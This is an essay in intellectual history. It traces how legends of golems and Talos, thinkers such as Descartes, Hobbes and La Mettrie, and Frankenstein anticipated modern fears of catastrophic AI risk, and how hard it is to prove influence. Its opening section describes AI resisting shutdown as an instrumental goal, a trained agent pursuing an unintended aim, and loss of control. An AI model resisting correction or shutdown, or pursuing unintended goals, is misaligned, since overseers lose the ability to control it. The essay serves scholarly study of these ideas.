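# How Stories and Philosophy Shaped Early Concern About Artificial Agents and Catastrophic Risk

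## What this history is about and how influence can be shown

People have told stories since antiquity about artificial beings that act on their own. Philosophers and novelists argued over what such beings might do to their makers long before engineers could build one. From the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and computer scientists made similar arguments about computers, and many in those fields now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible danger to humanity. In 2023, leading scientists and executives signed a statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell (2023) open *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale harms from AI, with that statement, and a few paragraphs later they trace the worry back to a Victorian newspaper letter and a Czech play. We need evidence to tell whether such works influenced the scientists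 or only came before them.

### The terms

An artificial agent is a made thing that pursues aims by its own actions. For example, a program asked to arrange a journey is an artificial agent if it searches for trains, compares prices and pays for the ticket without asking again. An automaton is a machine, in legend or in fact, that moves or acts by itself, but it need not have an aim. A clockwork bird that flaps its wings is an automaton but not an artificial agent. Current technical usage of "agent" is narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, reserves "AI agent" for an AI that makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes over several steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Its glossary comes with a warning that other authors define the same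 terms differently.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as a cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity for months. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Many large harms fall well short of existential ones. In the "flash crash" of 2010, an example from Critch and Russell, trading programs from many firms interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, but people then stepped in and reversed the damage.

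Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what people intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical examination of the argument that AI would disempower humanity, includes a small example of alignment failing. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it acquired the aim of collecting keys. When it was put in a place with many keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

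Literal obedience means carrying out the words of an order in a way that defeats its purpose. A household robot that hears "I don't want to see any dirty dishes" and buries them in the garden has obeyed literally. The key collector failed because training left it with an aim that nobody chose, not because someone gave it a badly worded order. A tale about a careless command is therefore only a partial forerunner of the alignment problem.

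### Four claims

The modern worry is a bundle, and its parts have different ages. It comes apart into four claims:

1. Machines may surpass people.
2. They may pursue aims that people did not mean.
3. They may improve themselves quickly.
4. People may be unable to stop them.

The strong form of surpassing is superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent". Superintelligence does not by itself imply a threat, since a machine could be a far better doctor than any human and still have the same goals as its patients.

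Unintended goals contribute to the threat from artificial agents, but less than one might suppose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is technically misaligned, but it is no cause for worry. An argument for catastrophic risk must also show that an unintended goal could matter so much to the system that it outweighs the badness of pushing humanity aside.

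The claim about self-improvement is mostly about time. In an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, people who noticed that a machine had the wrong aim might have little time to correct it.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how much has to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold. Its wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss is not permanent. One reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown is that staying switched on is an instrumental goal,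 meaning that it helps with almost any final aim. Experts disagree widely about how likely a full loss of control is. The milder problem already exists, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

People often confuse unintended aims with loss of control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' legal duty to regulate AI, criticizes this confusion and distinguishes an "alignment problem" from a "control problem". The key collector shows why the distinction is useful, because its aim was wrong but anyone could have turned it off.

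The four claims do not cover everything that could go wrong. Critch and Russell observed that most research papers on societal-scale risk had focused on a single misaligned system. Their own classification also includes criminal and military use, and harms for which no single maker is accountable. Any history built on the four claims has the same narrower focus as those papers.

### Precedent, transmission and constraint

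A story can relate to later research in three ways. It is a precedent if it came first, a case of transmission if researchers read and used it, and a constraint if it limited what researchers thought or could say. One story can be all three, but each relation needs its own evidence.

A text and its date are enough to establish a precedent. In Jewish tradition, a golem is a being made of earth and brought to life by sacred letters or names. Like a chatbot, it is set going by words and does roughly what people tell it. This likeness shows that somebody had a related thought centuries ago, but not that anyone who built a chatbot had heard of a golem.

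*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, provides a clearer case. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a machine that learns, makes others like itself and undergoes natural selection. Marshall's paper is a remarkable precedent, but it did not appear in the scholarly literature until 1994, so the early computer scientists can hardly have learned from it.

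Present-day arguments raise the same difficulty. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, found seven chains of reasoning, from six speakers, in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes a successor species. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Some of the six may have read Butler, or they may have connected evolution with machinery independently, as he did.

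Even a claim of precedent can attribute too much to an earlier writer. The historian Quentin Skinner warned in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) that scholars' expectations can produce a mythology in which earlier writers work on doctrines they had never heard of. His rule was that a writer cannot have meant something they could never have accepted as a description of their meaning. Černín (2023) adds in *Quentin Skinner's Attempt to Clarify Collingwood* that the rule does not ban modern words from historical writing. A historian can therefore say that a golem tale contains literal obedience, but not that its teller was contributing to AI safety.

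Showing that an idea passed from a book to a later thinker requires evidence that the thinker read the book, and a citation is the best evidence. When Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, he named Butler's novel *Erewhon*, so he knew the book and thought it made his point. Letters, diaries and private papers can also provide evidence of reading. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, built an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to find out what part literature played in his life and work. Evidence that someone had access to a book is weaker, because it shows only that they could have read it. Blau (2023), in *Intellectual history as a symbiosis between history and philosophy*, gives the example of a historian who goes through the contents of a seventeenth-century library to see what an author could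 have read.

A citation doesn't show how much the book mattered. Under Skinner's full test for influence, the later writer must have known the earlier one's work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have arrived at it independently. Skinner admitted that the last condition is very hard to meet. The Finnish scholar Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, went further and judged intellectual influence practically impossible to prove. Transmission is a weaker claim, that someone read a work and used it. They might still have reached the same conclusion without it, as Turing might well have.

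Claims that science fiction inspired science call for caution. According to Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, science fiction very rarely influences science directly, and claims that it did often turn out to be apocryphal. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say.

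Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard looked for smaller effects in *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom. One interviewee traced a wish to work on robot minds to Isaac Asimov's stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had given the team no research ideas but had made them want a cooler interface. Fiction influenced ambition in the first case and style in the second, but neither influence amounts to an argument about risk. The study also can't show how common such effects are, because it relied on twenty people in one country recalling their own reading.

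Constraint is the hardest of the three to show, because the evidence has to be of something that did not happen. A researcher's testimony about avoiding a subject would count, as would a record of a decision that changed because of a film, but a story's popularity would not. Dillon's interviewees said they had to contend with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* when they explained their work to the public, which is decent evidence of a limit on what they could say. Limits on what researchers thought are harder to show. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2025) wonders how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is about AI and how much is about an imagined technology. The suspicion is reasonable, but it needs specific cases to support it.

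### The histories so far

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, published a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) that is a useful starting point for this history. Its thirteen entries run from 1863 to 1993, most with long quotations, and cover plays and novels as well as lectures on mathematics. Muehlhauser traces the claim that machines may surpass us to Samuel Butler in 1863, and the idea that they may have aims nobody intended to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* in 1947. By his dating, the mathematician John von Neumann came very close to describing an intelligence explosion in 1949, ten years before I. J. Good described it, and Good argued in 1970 that switching off the power might not stop a machine.

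Muehlhauser's timeline is also a search for early versions of ideas he already held. He filed Williamson's story under "perverse instantiation", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's then-unpublished book, and a 1977 novel about a computer worm under "the treacherous turn", from the same book. When a reader proposed *The Terminator* in the comments, as the thing most people think of when AI risk comes up, Muehlhauser replied that it had introduced no important new idea. Requiring a new idea is sensible for a catalogue of ideas, but it excludes the works whose effects a historian of influence would most want to follow. Muehlhauser also remarked that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he did not already know, but that he had found none. The old literature may have held none, but a search that recognises ideas by their likeness to familiar ones would give the same result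 even if it had.

Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas grew and changed as they "passed from mind to mind", but a list of dates cannot show that one writer influenced another. The timeline also left out evidence that did exist, because it cut off its quotation from Turing just before the words that name *Erewhon*. It only listed Karel Čapek after Butler, but *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves based on Muehlhauser's series, said that science fiction writers, most notably Čapek, "picked up" Butler's idea. The article offered no evidence that Čapek had read Butler.

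Taylor and Dorin are more careful on this point. They record that E. M. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler, and they write only of "echoes" where resemblance is their only evidence. They also include hopeful visions of life with machines, which fall outside the scope of a timeline of risks. They state most of their review's limits themselves. They searched mainly in English, so Čapek's Czech play is an exception among British and American works, and they concede a possible "dystopian bias" in a body of writing that came predominantly from young white men. Their subject is machines that reproduce and evolve, and their review ends around the 1950s. Someone who relied on it alone would miss the golem and think the whole tradition more Darwinian than it was.

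Technical papers sometimes give a much shorter history. Critch and Russell take two sentences to say that the risk was first recognised in fiction, by Butler and Čapek, and that warnings from Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good followed. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, begin with the Greek myth of Cadmus, who sowed dragon's teeth that grew into soldiers. Others leave fiction out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field of AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) dates discussion of the risks of autonomous AI to the 1990s and early 2000s, although it also counts Wiener, who died in 1964, among the pioneers.

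These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Roytburg and Miller describe a research community, which is young, while Critch and Russell trace when an idea first appeared. Critch and Russell have the order of publication right, but that order doesn't show whether Turing or Wiener learned anything from Čapek.

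## Golems and mechanical servants in myth and legend

Stories of made servants are far older than Butler or Čapek, and in the earliest ones the servants behave well. In book 18 of Homer's *Iliad*, the goddess Thetis visits Hephaestus, the lame god of metalwork, and finds him making twenty tripods, three-legged stands on golden wheels that will roll to the gods' assembly and back by themselves. Golden attendants who look like living girls hold him up as he walks. Homer gives them understanding, speech and strength, which makes them closer to artificial agents than the tripods are. Hephaestus's creations all move as he wishes, and nothing goes wrong, though Homer mentions no way of stopping them.

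Aristotle used Homer's tripods in an argument about slavery. In the first book of the *Politics*, he wrote that if every tool could do its own work, either on command or by seeing what to do in advance, and shuttles wove cloth by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He was explaining why households kept slaves, whom he classed as living tools, rather than predicting that self-working tools would exist. He quotes Homer's line about the tripods, which shows that he drew on the story directly, but he used it to make a point about labour. Nothing in the passage suggests that self-working tools might be dangerous.

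Talos, the bronze guard of Crete, is dangerous only to outsiders, and he fails because an enemy exploits his one weak point. In the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BCE by Apollonius of Rhodes, Zeus has made him the island's guard, and he circles it three times a day and throws rocks at approaching ships. His weak point is a vein at the ankle, covered by thin skin. The sorceress Medea bewitches him from the deck of the *Argo*, he grazes the ankle on a rock, and the fluid that keeps him alive runs out like molten lead. In a later handbook attributed to Apollodorus, a nail closes the vein, and in one version Medea pulls it out after promising to make him immortal. Talos may not have been made by anyone. Apollonius calls him the last of a race of bronze men, while the handbook also records a tradition that Hephaestus gave him to King Minos.

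In the *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist book that probably took its present form around the fourth century CE, a craftsman called Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings and dances. At the end of the performance it winks at the king's concubines, apparently without being ordered to. The furious king wants to execute Yan Shi, the only person in danger in the story. Yan Shi quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king then tests its organs and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. His anger turns to admiration.

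### The golem as a test of holiness

The Hebrew word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it refers to the speaker's unformed body. Later rabbis used it for an unfinished vessel and for a clod, the opposite of a wise man, as the texts in Sefaria's *Torah on the Town* show.

In the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and lore, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer. He concludes that one of his colleagues made this being and tells it to return to its dust. Later tradition treats this as the first golem story, though the Aramaic text calls the being only "a man". One of the English translations on Sefaria adds "a golem".

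The Talmud does not say how Rava made his man, but the lines around the story, in Sefaria's *The Golem*, suggest that the power came from holiness and learning. Just before it, Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that sin separates people from God. Just after it, two other sages obtain a calf by studying a book of creation every Sabbath eve, and they eat it. Nobody gives Rava's man a task, the only thing that goes wrong is that he cannot speak, and Zeira's words are enough to end him.

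Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin* (2016), reads the calf as a joke at the expense of human fantasies of omnipotence. An essay in Sapir (2023) compares Rava's attitude to "tech-bro power", the belief that if you can do something you should, and reads Zeira as pointing out the gap between the ambition and the result. Both readings fault the maker and do not treat the man he made as a threat.

Medieval Jewish mystics turned the making of a golem into a ritual. The *Sefer Yetzirah*, or Book of Creation, derives the world from ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in the Rhineland used it as a manual. According to Schäfer, they shaped a figure from unworked soil and recited long tables of letter combinations over it. If they got the order right, the figure came to life and rose from the ground. Reciting the combinations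 in reverse returned it to the earth. This golem did no work. Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, thought the exercise was contemplative and its purpose "purely psychic", as quoted in Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*.

Reversing the letters used to make a golem resembles using an off switch, and at least one rabbinic commentator also gave it a religious meaning. He retold a tale in which the sage Ben Sira makes a golem from letters and the prophet Jeremiah rebukes him. Ben Sira asks what he can do, since the golem already exists. Jeremiah tells him to reverse the letter combinations, and the golem returns to dust. The commentator concluded that making a golem was no reason to think oneself a god, because God's creations do not come undone in this way.

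### The golem that grew

The golem first becomes dangerous in stories about Elijah Ba'al Shem, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Chelm in Poland. ("Ba'al Shem", master of the name, was a title for people who worked wonders with the names of God.) *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) summarises a letter, printed in 1674, in which the German scholar Christoph Arnold described Elijah's golem. Elijah makes it to do housework and brings it to life by writing *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. The golem keeps growing bigger and stronger. To stop it, he must rub out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead", but by the time he decides to do this, he can no longer reach the forehead. He orders the golem to bend down and take off his boots. When he removes the letter, the golem falls on him and crushes him.

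The golem in this story obeys every order, including the last one, and the method of stopping it works. Elijah dies because he waits until the golem has outgrown his reach and then stands underneath it. Of the four claims in the modern worry about AI, the tale comes closest to the fourth, that people may be unable to stop what they have made. It has little to do with the first three, because the golem surpasses its maker only in size and strength, shows no sign of an aim of its own, and grows without redesigning itself.

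Elijah's descendants told the story differently. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi, wrote down what he had heard from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. In his account, which Leiman (2007) translates in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, Elijah saw the golem growing larger and larger and "feared that the Golem would destroy the universe". He pulled the holy name from its forehead and it crumbled to dust, but the golem injured him as he did so, scarring his face.

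Emden's story is a precedent for two later ideas, that a maker can foresee harm on the largest possible scale and that he can act before it happens. Emden gives the golem no motive, so the wound could as easily be an accident as self-defence. The story is therefore not a clear precedent for a creation that resists being switched off.

Accounts disagree about where and when Emden published this. Leiman cites responsum 82 in the second volume of *She'elat Ya'avetz*, Emden's collected answers to legal questions. Two standard bibliographies date that volume to 1759, but the auction house Kestenbaum (2008) pointed out in a catalogue entry that it includes a 1770 exchange with the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, so the passage Leiman translates reached print in 1770. Leiman also lists parallel passages in books Emden published in 1748 and 1768, and in a memoir an editor published in 1896, so some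 form of the story was probably in print by 1748. Emden must have heard it before his father died in 1718.

The story soon changed how a rabbi read the Talmud. Ashkenazi had considered whether a man made with the Book of Creation could count towards the ten men that communal prayer requires. He argued from Zeira's dismissal of Rava's man that such a being was of no use for this. A later rabbi, whose comment is among Sefaria's texts, replied that the argument fails, because Zeira could have had a different reason. A made man can do damage that outweighs its usefulness, and for evidence he cited Emden's responsa. He had taken a danger from the Chelm story and found room for it in a passage that mentions none. (He still thought the being unfit for the prayer quorum, since it was an animal in human form.)

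### How the golem came to Prague

Most people who have heard of the golem associate it with Prague and Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel, known as the Maharal. Loew was a real scholar who died in 1609, but the golem legend became attached to him only much later.

Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, looked for earlier mentions of the golem in the sources most likely to contain them. He found none in Loew's voluminous writings or epitaph, in a chronicle by Loew's contemporary David Gans, or in the first sustained biography of Loew, from 1745. In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, a Jew living in Germany, answered the charge that Jews made golems out of clay by writing that the golems in these lands were born from their mothers' bodies. Leiman allows that Aufhausen was defending Jews against a hostile book and had reason to play the subject down. But Aufhausen also had the encouragement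 of scholars in Prague, who would have known if there had recently been a golem in the city.

The best evidence is a sermon from 1780 by Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a rabbi born in Prague, who wanted to prove that golems had existed close to his own time. He listed several examples, including Elijah's golem and one that he credited to Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439, but he did not mention Loew. This omission is stronger evidence than silence usually is, because Weil was looking for this kind of example and had lived in Prague for many years.

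The first known printed version with Loew as the maker dates from 1836, and an oral tradition comes from the year before. Leiman concludes that the link arose between 1780 and 1835, perhaps when storytellers transferred Kara's golem to a more famous rabbi. *How the Golem Came to Prague* (Dekel and Gurley, 2013) also places the legend's emergence in the first half of the nineteenth century. By then the Chelm story was circulating among German Romantics. Jacob Grimm published Arnold's version in 1808, and Gelbin traces it from there to the novelist Achim von Arnim, who in 1812 became the first to build extensive fiction on it.

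Rubin (2013) notes that early modern stories very rarely describe trouble controlling a golem, and that the full Loew story most people now know developed only in the twentieth century. In that version, Loew brings a clay figure to life by putting the name of God in its mouth. The golem serves him and protects the Jews of the city, and he takes the name out before each Sabbath so that it can rest. One Friday he forgets, and the golem goes on a rampage. In the Jewish Museum Berlin's retelling, it smashes buildings and uproots trees until Loew pulls the name from its mouth, which stops it at once. A version printed in 1837 already connects the golem with the Friday evening service, at which the congregation recited the Sabbath psalm twice.

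In 1909, Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published the book that made this golem famous. He presented it as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law from the "Royal Library in Metz", but *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (Leiman, 2004) established that no such library existed. Rosenberg's golem exposes people who plot to accuse Jews of ritual murder, and it never kills anyone. Today the story usually ends in a "murderous rampage", according to *What Are the Origins of the Golem Legend?* (Bennington-Castro, 2026). Anyone who cites the golem as a centuries-old warning about killer machines is relying on an ending that dates from after the invention of the steam engine and is missing from Rosenberg's book, the most influential version of the tale.

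The golem's literal obedience also seems to be a late addition to the legend. In a well-known episode, Loew's wife sets the golem to housework and it carries water until the house floods. Schäfer says Goethe's ballad about the sorcerer's apprentice descends directly from this misuse of the golem, but Goethe published it in 1797, almost forty years before the first known printed tale of Loew's golem. Gelbin treats the ballad as a model for later golem stories, which fits the dates better.

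Stories of artificial servants from Homer to the Prague golem share the theme of labour. SF Encyclopedia's *Golem* describes the legend as being about the most complex tool imaginable, one that looks and superficially acts like us. Arnold's golem does the housework and Loew's patrols the streets. Both resemble the tools Aristotle imagined, which work on command, but the storytellers raised the new question of what such a tool might do when its owner was careless.

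### The golem among the computers

Several founders of AI are said to have descended from Rabbi Loew. The claim goes back to a footnote in *The Second Self* (1984), a book on computer culture by the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Morgan Tamplin quoted the footnote in *Robots and Golems* (Tamplin, Miller and Boyarin, 1990), an exchange on an email list for humanities scholars. According to Turkle, Marvin Minsky, Gerald Sussman and Joel Moses, all researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), grew up with a family tradition that they were Loew's descendants. Moses also told her that John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener had considered themselves descendants.

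Turkle's report is sound but limited, since she recorded a tradition in three families and hearsay about two more men. She did not establish that anyone was descended from Loew, and Tamplin asked the list whether anybody had substantiated the claims. Substantiating them would be hard, because even the 1745 account of Loew's family is, in Leiman's words, "riddled with inaccuracies". For the history of ideas, the researchers' ancestry matters less than whether they grew up with the legend. They probably did, but the footnote does not show that it affected their work.

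A better-documented link between the golem legend and computers comes from Israel. The Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot had run its first computer, the WEIZAC, from 1955, and completed a successor in 1963. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem heard about the new machine and suggested to Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, that he call it "Golem Aleph", or Golem No. 1. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why, and the name caught on. An undated report, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, put the machine's cost at $800,000 and mentioned plans for a "Super Golem" that would forecast the next day's weather.

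On 17 June 1965, a year after Wiener published *God and Golem, Inc.*, Scholem gave an address comparing the golem of Prague with a new golem, the computer. Letters gave life to the old golem, while the new one needed only two symbols, zero and one, which Scholem thought the old mystics would have welcomed as a simplification. The new golem ran on electricity instead of the power of God's name. The golem of Prague had grown, whereas computers would shrink. Scholem doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able "to learn and to improve himself", and he congratulated its makers on that.

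Scholem used the Prague story, including the rampage, although he knew better than almost anyone that the medieval golem was a ritual and not a servant. The popular version suited a computer much better. He complained that the institute had preferred applied mathematics and its "sinister possibilities" to his own proposal for an institute of demonology, then made a request of the golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." Loew's golem had threatened only a city. The fear for the whole world appears in Emden's story of Chelm, which Scholem had studied and was probably thinking of. The accounts of the day record a name and some good jokes but give no sign that the legend changed how Pekeris's team built or used the machine.

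## The artificial man in philosophy and Frankenstein, 1637 to 1826

Rabbi Zeira realised that Rava's man was a made being because the man was silent. In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes proposed a more demanding test of the same kind, though nothing suggests that he knew the story. He concluded that one could explain an animal entirely as a machine, but a person only in part.

In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes compared animal bodies with the automata of his day and thought the animal bodies, being made by God, were far better arranged. He argued that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, we would have no way to tell it from a real ape, but that we could tell a machine in human shape from a real person in two ways.

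Descartes thought speech was one way to tell a machine from a human. He granted that a machine could utter words, even ones that suited the situation. It might ask what we want if touched in one place, or cry out that it is hurt if touched in another. But he denied that it could arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human can.

The other test is general competence. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted without knowledge. Descartes reasoned that a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action, and that life presents far too many situations for any machine to contain an arrangement for each. Reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. Excelling at a single task is therefore no proof of a mind, since a clock made of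 wheels and weights has none and still keeps time better than we can.

Descartes called an all-round machine "morally impossible", meaning too unlikely to take seriously rather than self-contradictory. His argument wrongly assumes that every action needs its own arrangement of parts. A computer can switch from chess to bookkeeping without being rebuilt, and a chatbot can answer remarks that its makers never foresaw, so his speech test no longer separates people from machines. His competence test has held up better. *The Cartesian Test for Automatism* interprets it as a test of common sense and argues that this makes Descartes's procedure more demanding than the one Alan Turing later proposed. Descartes himself saw both tests as reasons to reject the first of the four claims in the modern worry, that machines may surpass people. He thought a machine could outdo people at any single task but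 not at all of them.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes was more willing to call a machine alive. In *Leviathan* (1651), he asked why, if life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part within, we should not say that a watch has "an artificial life". He described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He added that people can also imitate the human being by creating a state, "an artificial man" larger and stronger than the natural one. In his account, the sovereign power is the state's soul, officials are its joints, reward and punishment are the nerves that move them, and the people's safety is its business.

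Hobbes described an artificial agent stronger than its makers, with a purpose they gave it. The danger he had in mind in this passage was that it would break down, since he listed sedition as its sickness and civil war as its death. He did not worry here that it might turn on its makers. Later scholars have often treated Hobbes's state as a machine in the modern sense. Bhorat (2019) suggests that this reading overlooks what Hobbes meant by an automaton, a thing that moves itself.

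Most eighteenth-century readers could consider machines more lifelike than watches. In 1738 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a life-sized figure in Paris that played a real flute by blowing air and moving its fingers. He soon added a duck that flapped its wings and appeared to eat and digest grain, although the digestion was a trick.

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1747) that human beings are machines too, which Descartes had denied. His evidence was that fever, opium, hunger and sleep all change the mind by changing the body. He also argued that Vaucanson had needed more skill to build his flute player than his duck, and that a talking machine would take more still but could no longer be called impossible, especially in the hands of "a new Prometheus". If La Mettrie was right, Descartes's tests showed only the limits of engineering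 at the time.

Seventy years later Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus". La Mettrie had used the phrase before her, but this does not establish that she read him. Prometheus, who made men from clay in one Greek tradition and stole fire for them in another, was a common name for a bold inventor. Immanuel Kant had called Benjamin Franklin the Prometheus of modern times in the 1750s.

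### How human extinction became thinkable

None of these philosophers wrote that an artificial man might bring humanity to an end. According to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), they had no clear idea of human extinction to draw on. People had long told stories about the end of the world, but in those stories the end had a moral meaning, and something of value survived in heaven, among the gods or in a new creation. Human extinction is the bleaker idea that our species disappears for good while the physical universe continues. Even Jacob Emden's account of a golem whose maker feared it would destroy the universe does not contain this idea.

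Two beliefs made it hard to imagine humanity dying out permanently. One was that nature leaves no possibility unfilled for ever, so whatever dies out eventually returns. The other, common after astronomers accepted that the Earth was one planet among many, was that other worlds had people of their own. Moynihan's article *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020) credits three sciences with weakening these beliefs. Geologists uncovered a history of catastrophes, population scientists treated humanity as one species among others, and probability theory let people reason about disasters that had never happened.

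Fossils provided the most concrete evidence that species could go extinct. In the 1790s the French naturalist Georges Cuvier compared the bones of fossil elephants with those of living ones and showed that they belonged to different species. It was hard to argue that an animal as big as an elephant was still alive somewhere undiscovered, as defenders of the old view could argue about a missing shellfish. Moynihan counts 23 extinct species that Cuvier had identified by 1800, and if other species could go extinct, there was no obvious reason why humans could not.

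The change was gradual, and Moynihan's own timeline is less clear-cut than his claim that the idea "could not" exist until a few centuries ago. Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out through infertility. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it forever, yet in 1796 the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace was confident that civilization would re-emerge after a comet struck. Extinction reached popular fiction only in the 1810s.

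Shelley began *Frankenstein* in the summer of 1816, after the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 had spread a cloud of dust around the globe. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shelley, Mary Wollstonecraft* notes that people had no precedent to reassure them that the darkness would end. It also describes famine and unrest in Switzerland, where bad weather often kept Shelley and her friends indoors at Lord Byron's villa.

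### Why Victor destroys the second creature

In Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a man about eight feet tall from materials he collects in charnel houses, dissecting rooms and a slaughterhouse. He flees from it as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, who drive him out when he shows himself. He later murders Victor's young brother, then finds Victor and demands a female companion. Victor agrees on condition that the pair leave Europe for ever. He sets to work on a remote Orkney island, but with the female half finished he stops to think about what he is doing. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

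1. Victor cannot know what the female will want. She may be far more malignant than her mate, and she has not agreed to his promise to live away from people.
2. If the two stay together they will have children, and their kind will multiply.
3. Such a race might put the existence of humanity in danger.
4. Victor has no right to impose that danger on all future generations for his own benefit.
5. Therefore he must not finish her.

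The danger of extinction depends on the two creatures having children. The first creature threatens to kill Victor's family and "thousands of others", which would be a catastrophe, but two creatures without descendants could hardly wipe out humankind. The obvious remedy is to make a female who cannot bear children. Victor chose the first creature's size and features, so he might have managed this, but he never thinks of it. An infertile female might also have become a murderer, but she would not have threatened the species. The modern argument about AI does not assume that the agents can have children, because anyone with a computer can copy a program.

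Victor is sure that there would be children, but he says only that they "might" make human existence precarious and that he would "perhaps" be sacrificing the whole human race for his own peace. His argument therefore depends on how much people could lose and on their having no say in the risk, rather than on a prediction of disaster. Many writers on existential risk argue in the same way, among them Derek Parfit, who asked in 1984 why extinction would be so much worse than a disaster with a few survivors.

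The creature has already argued the opposite, and Victor once found his argument persuasive. The creature says that he is malicious because he is miserable, and that a companion would remove the cause. The two would live in the wilds of South America on acorns and berries. Refusal is also dangerous, because after Victor destroys the female, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride. Victor still maintains as he dies that he chose correctly. He says he owed the creature happiness but owed more to his fellow humans, because they included "a greater proportion of happiness or misery". This later defence weighs the welfare of the many against that of one and does not mention extinction.

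This argument may not be Victor's real motive. He already finds the work loathsome, and when he looks up and sees the creature grinning at the window, he tears the female apart "with a sensation of madness". He also condemns an entire "race of devils" because of the conduct of one creature, whom almost everyone had attacked on sight. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, Harper (2021) warns that ideas about preventing human extinction have a dark history. Victor's readiness to judge a whole people before it exists is a small fictional example of how such ideas can go wrong.

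The passage is still a remarkable precedent, because it describes a made being with unknown aims, greater strength than its maker and a possible effect on the whole human species. The danger grows through births rather than anything like an intelligence explosion. Moynihan dates the first speculation about extinction by human action to the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky in 1844. Odoevsky imagined humanity killing itself after its resources ran out, whereas Victor fears that a rival species would kill humanity. But a human would have made that species, so on a broad definition Shelley speculated about extinction by human action 26 years before Odoevsky.

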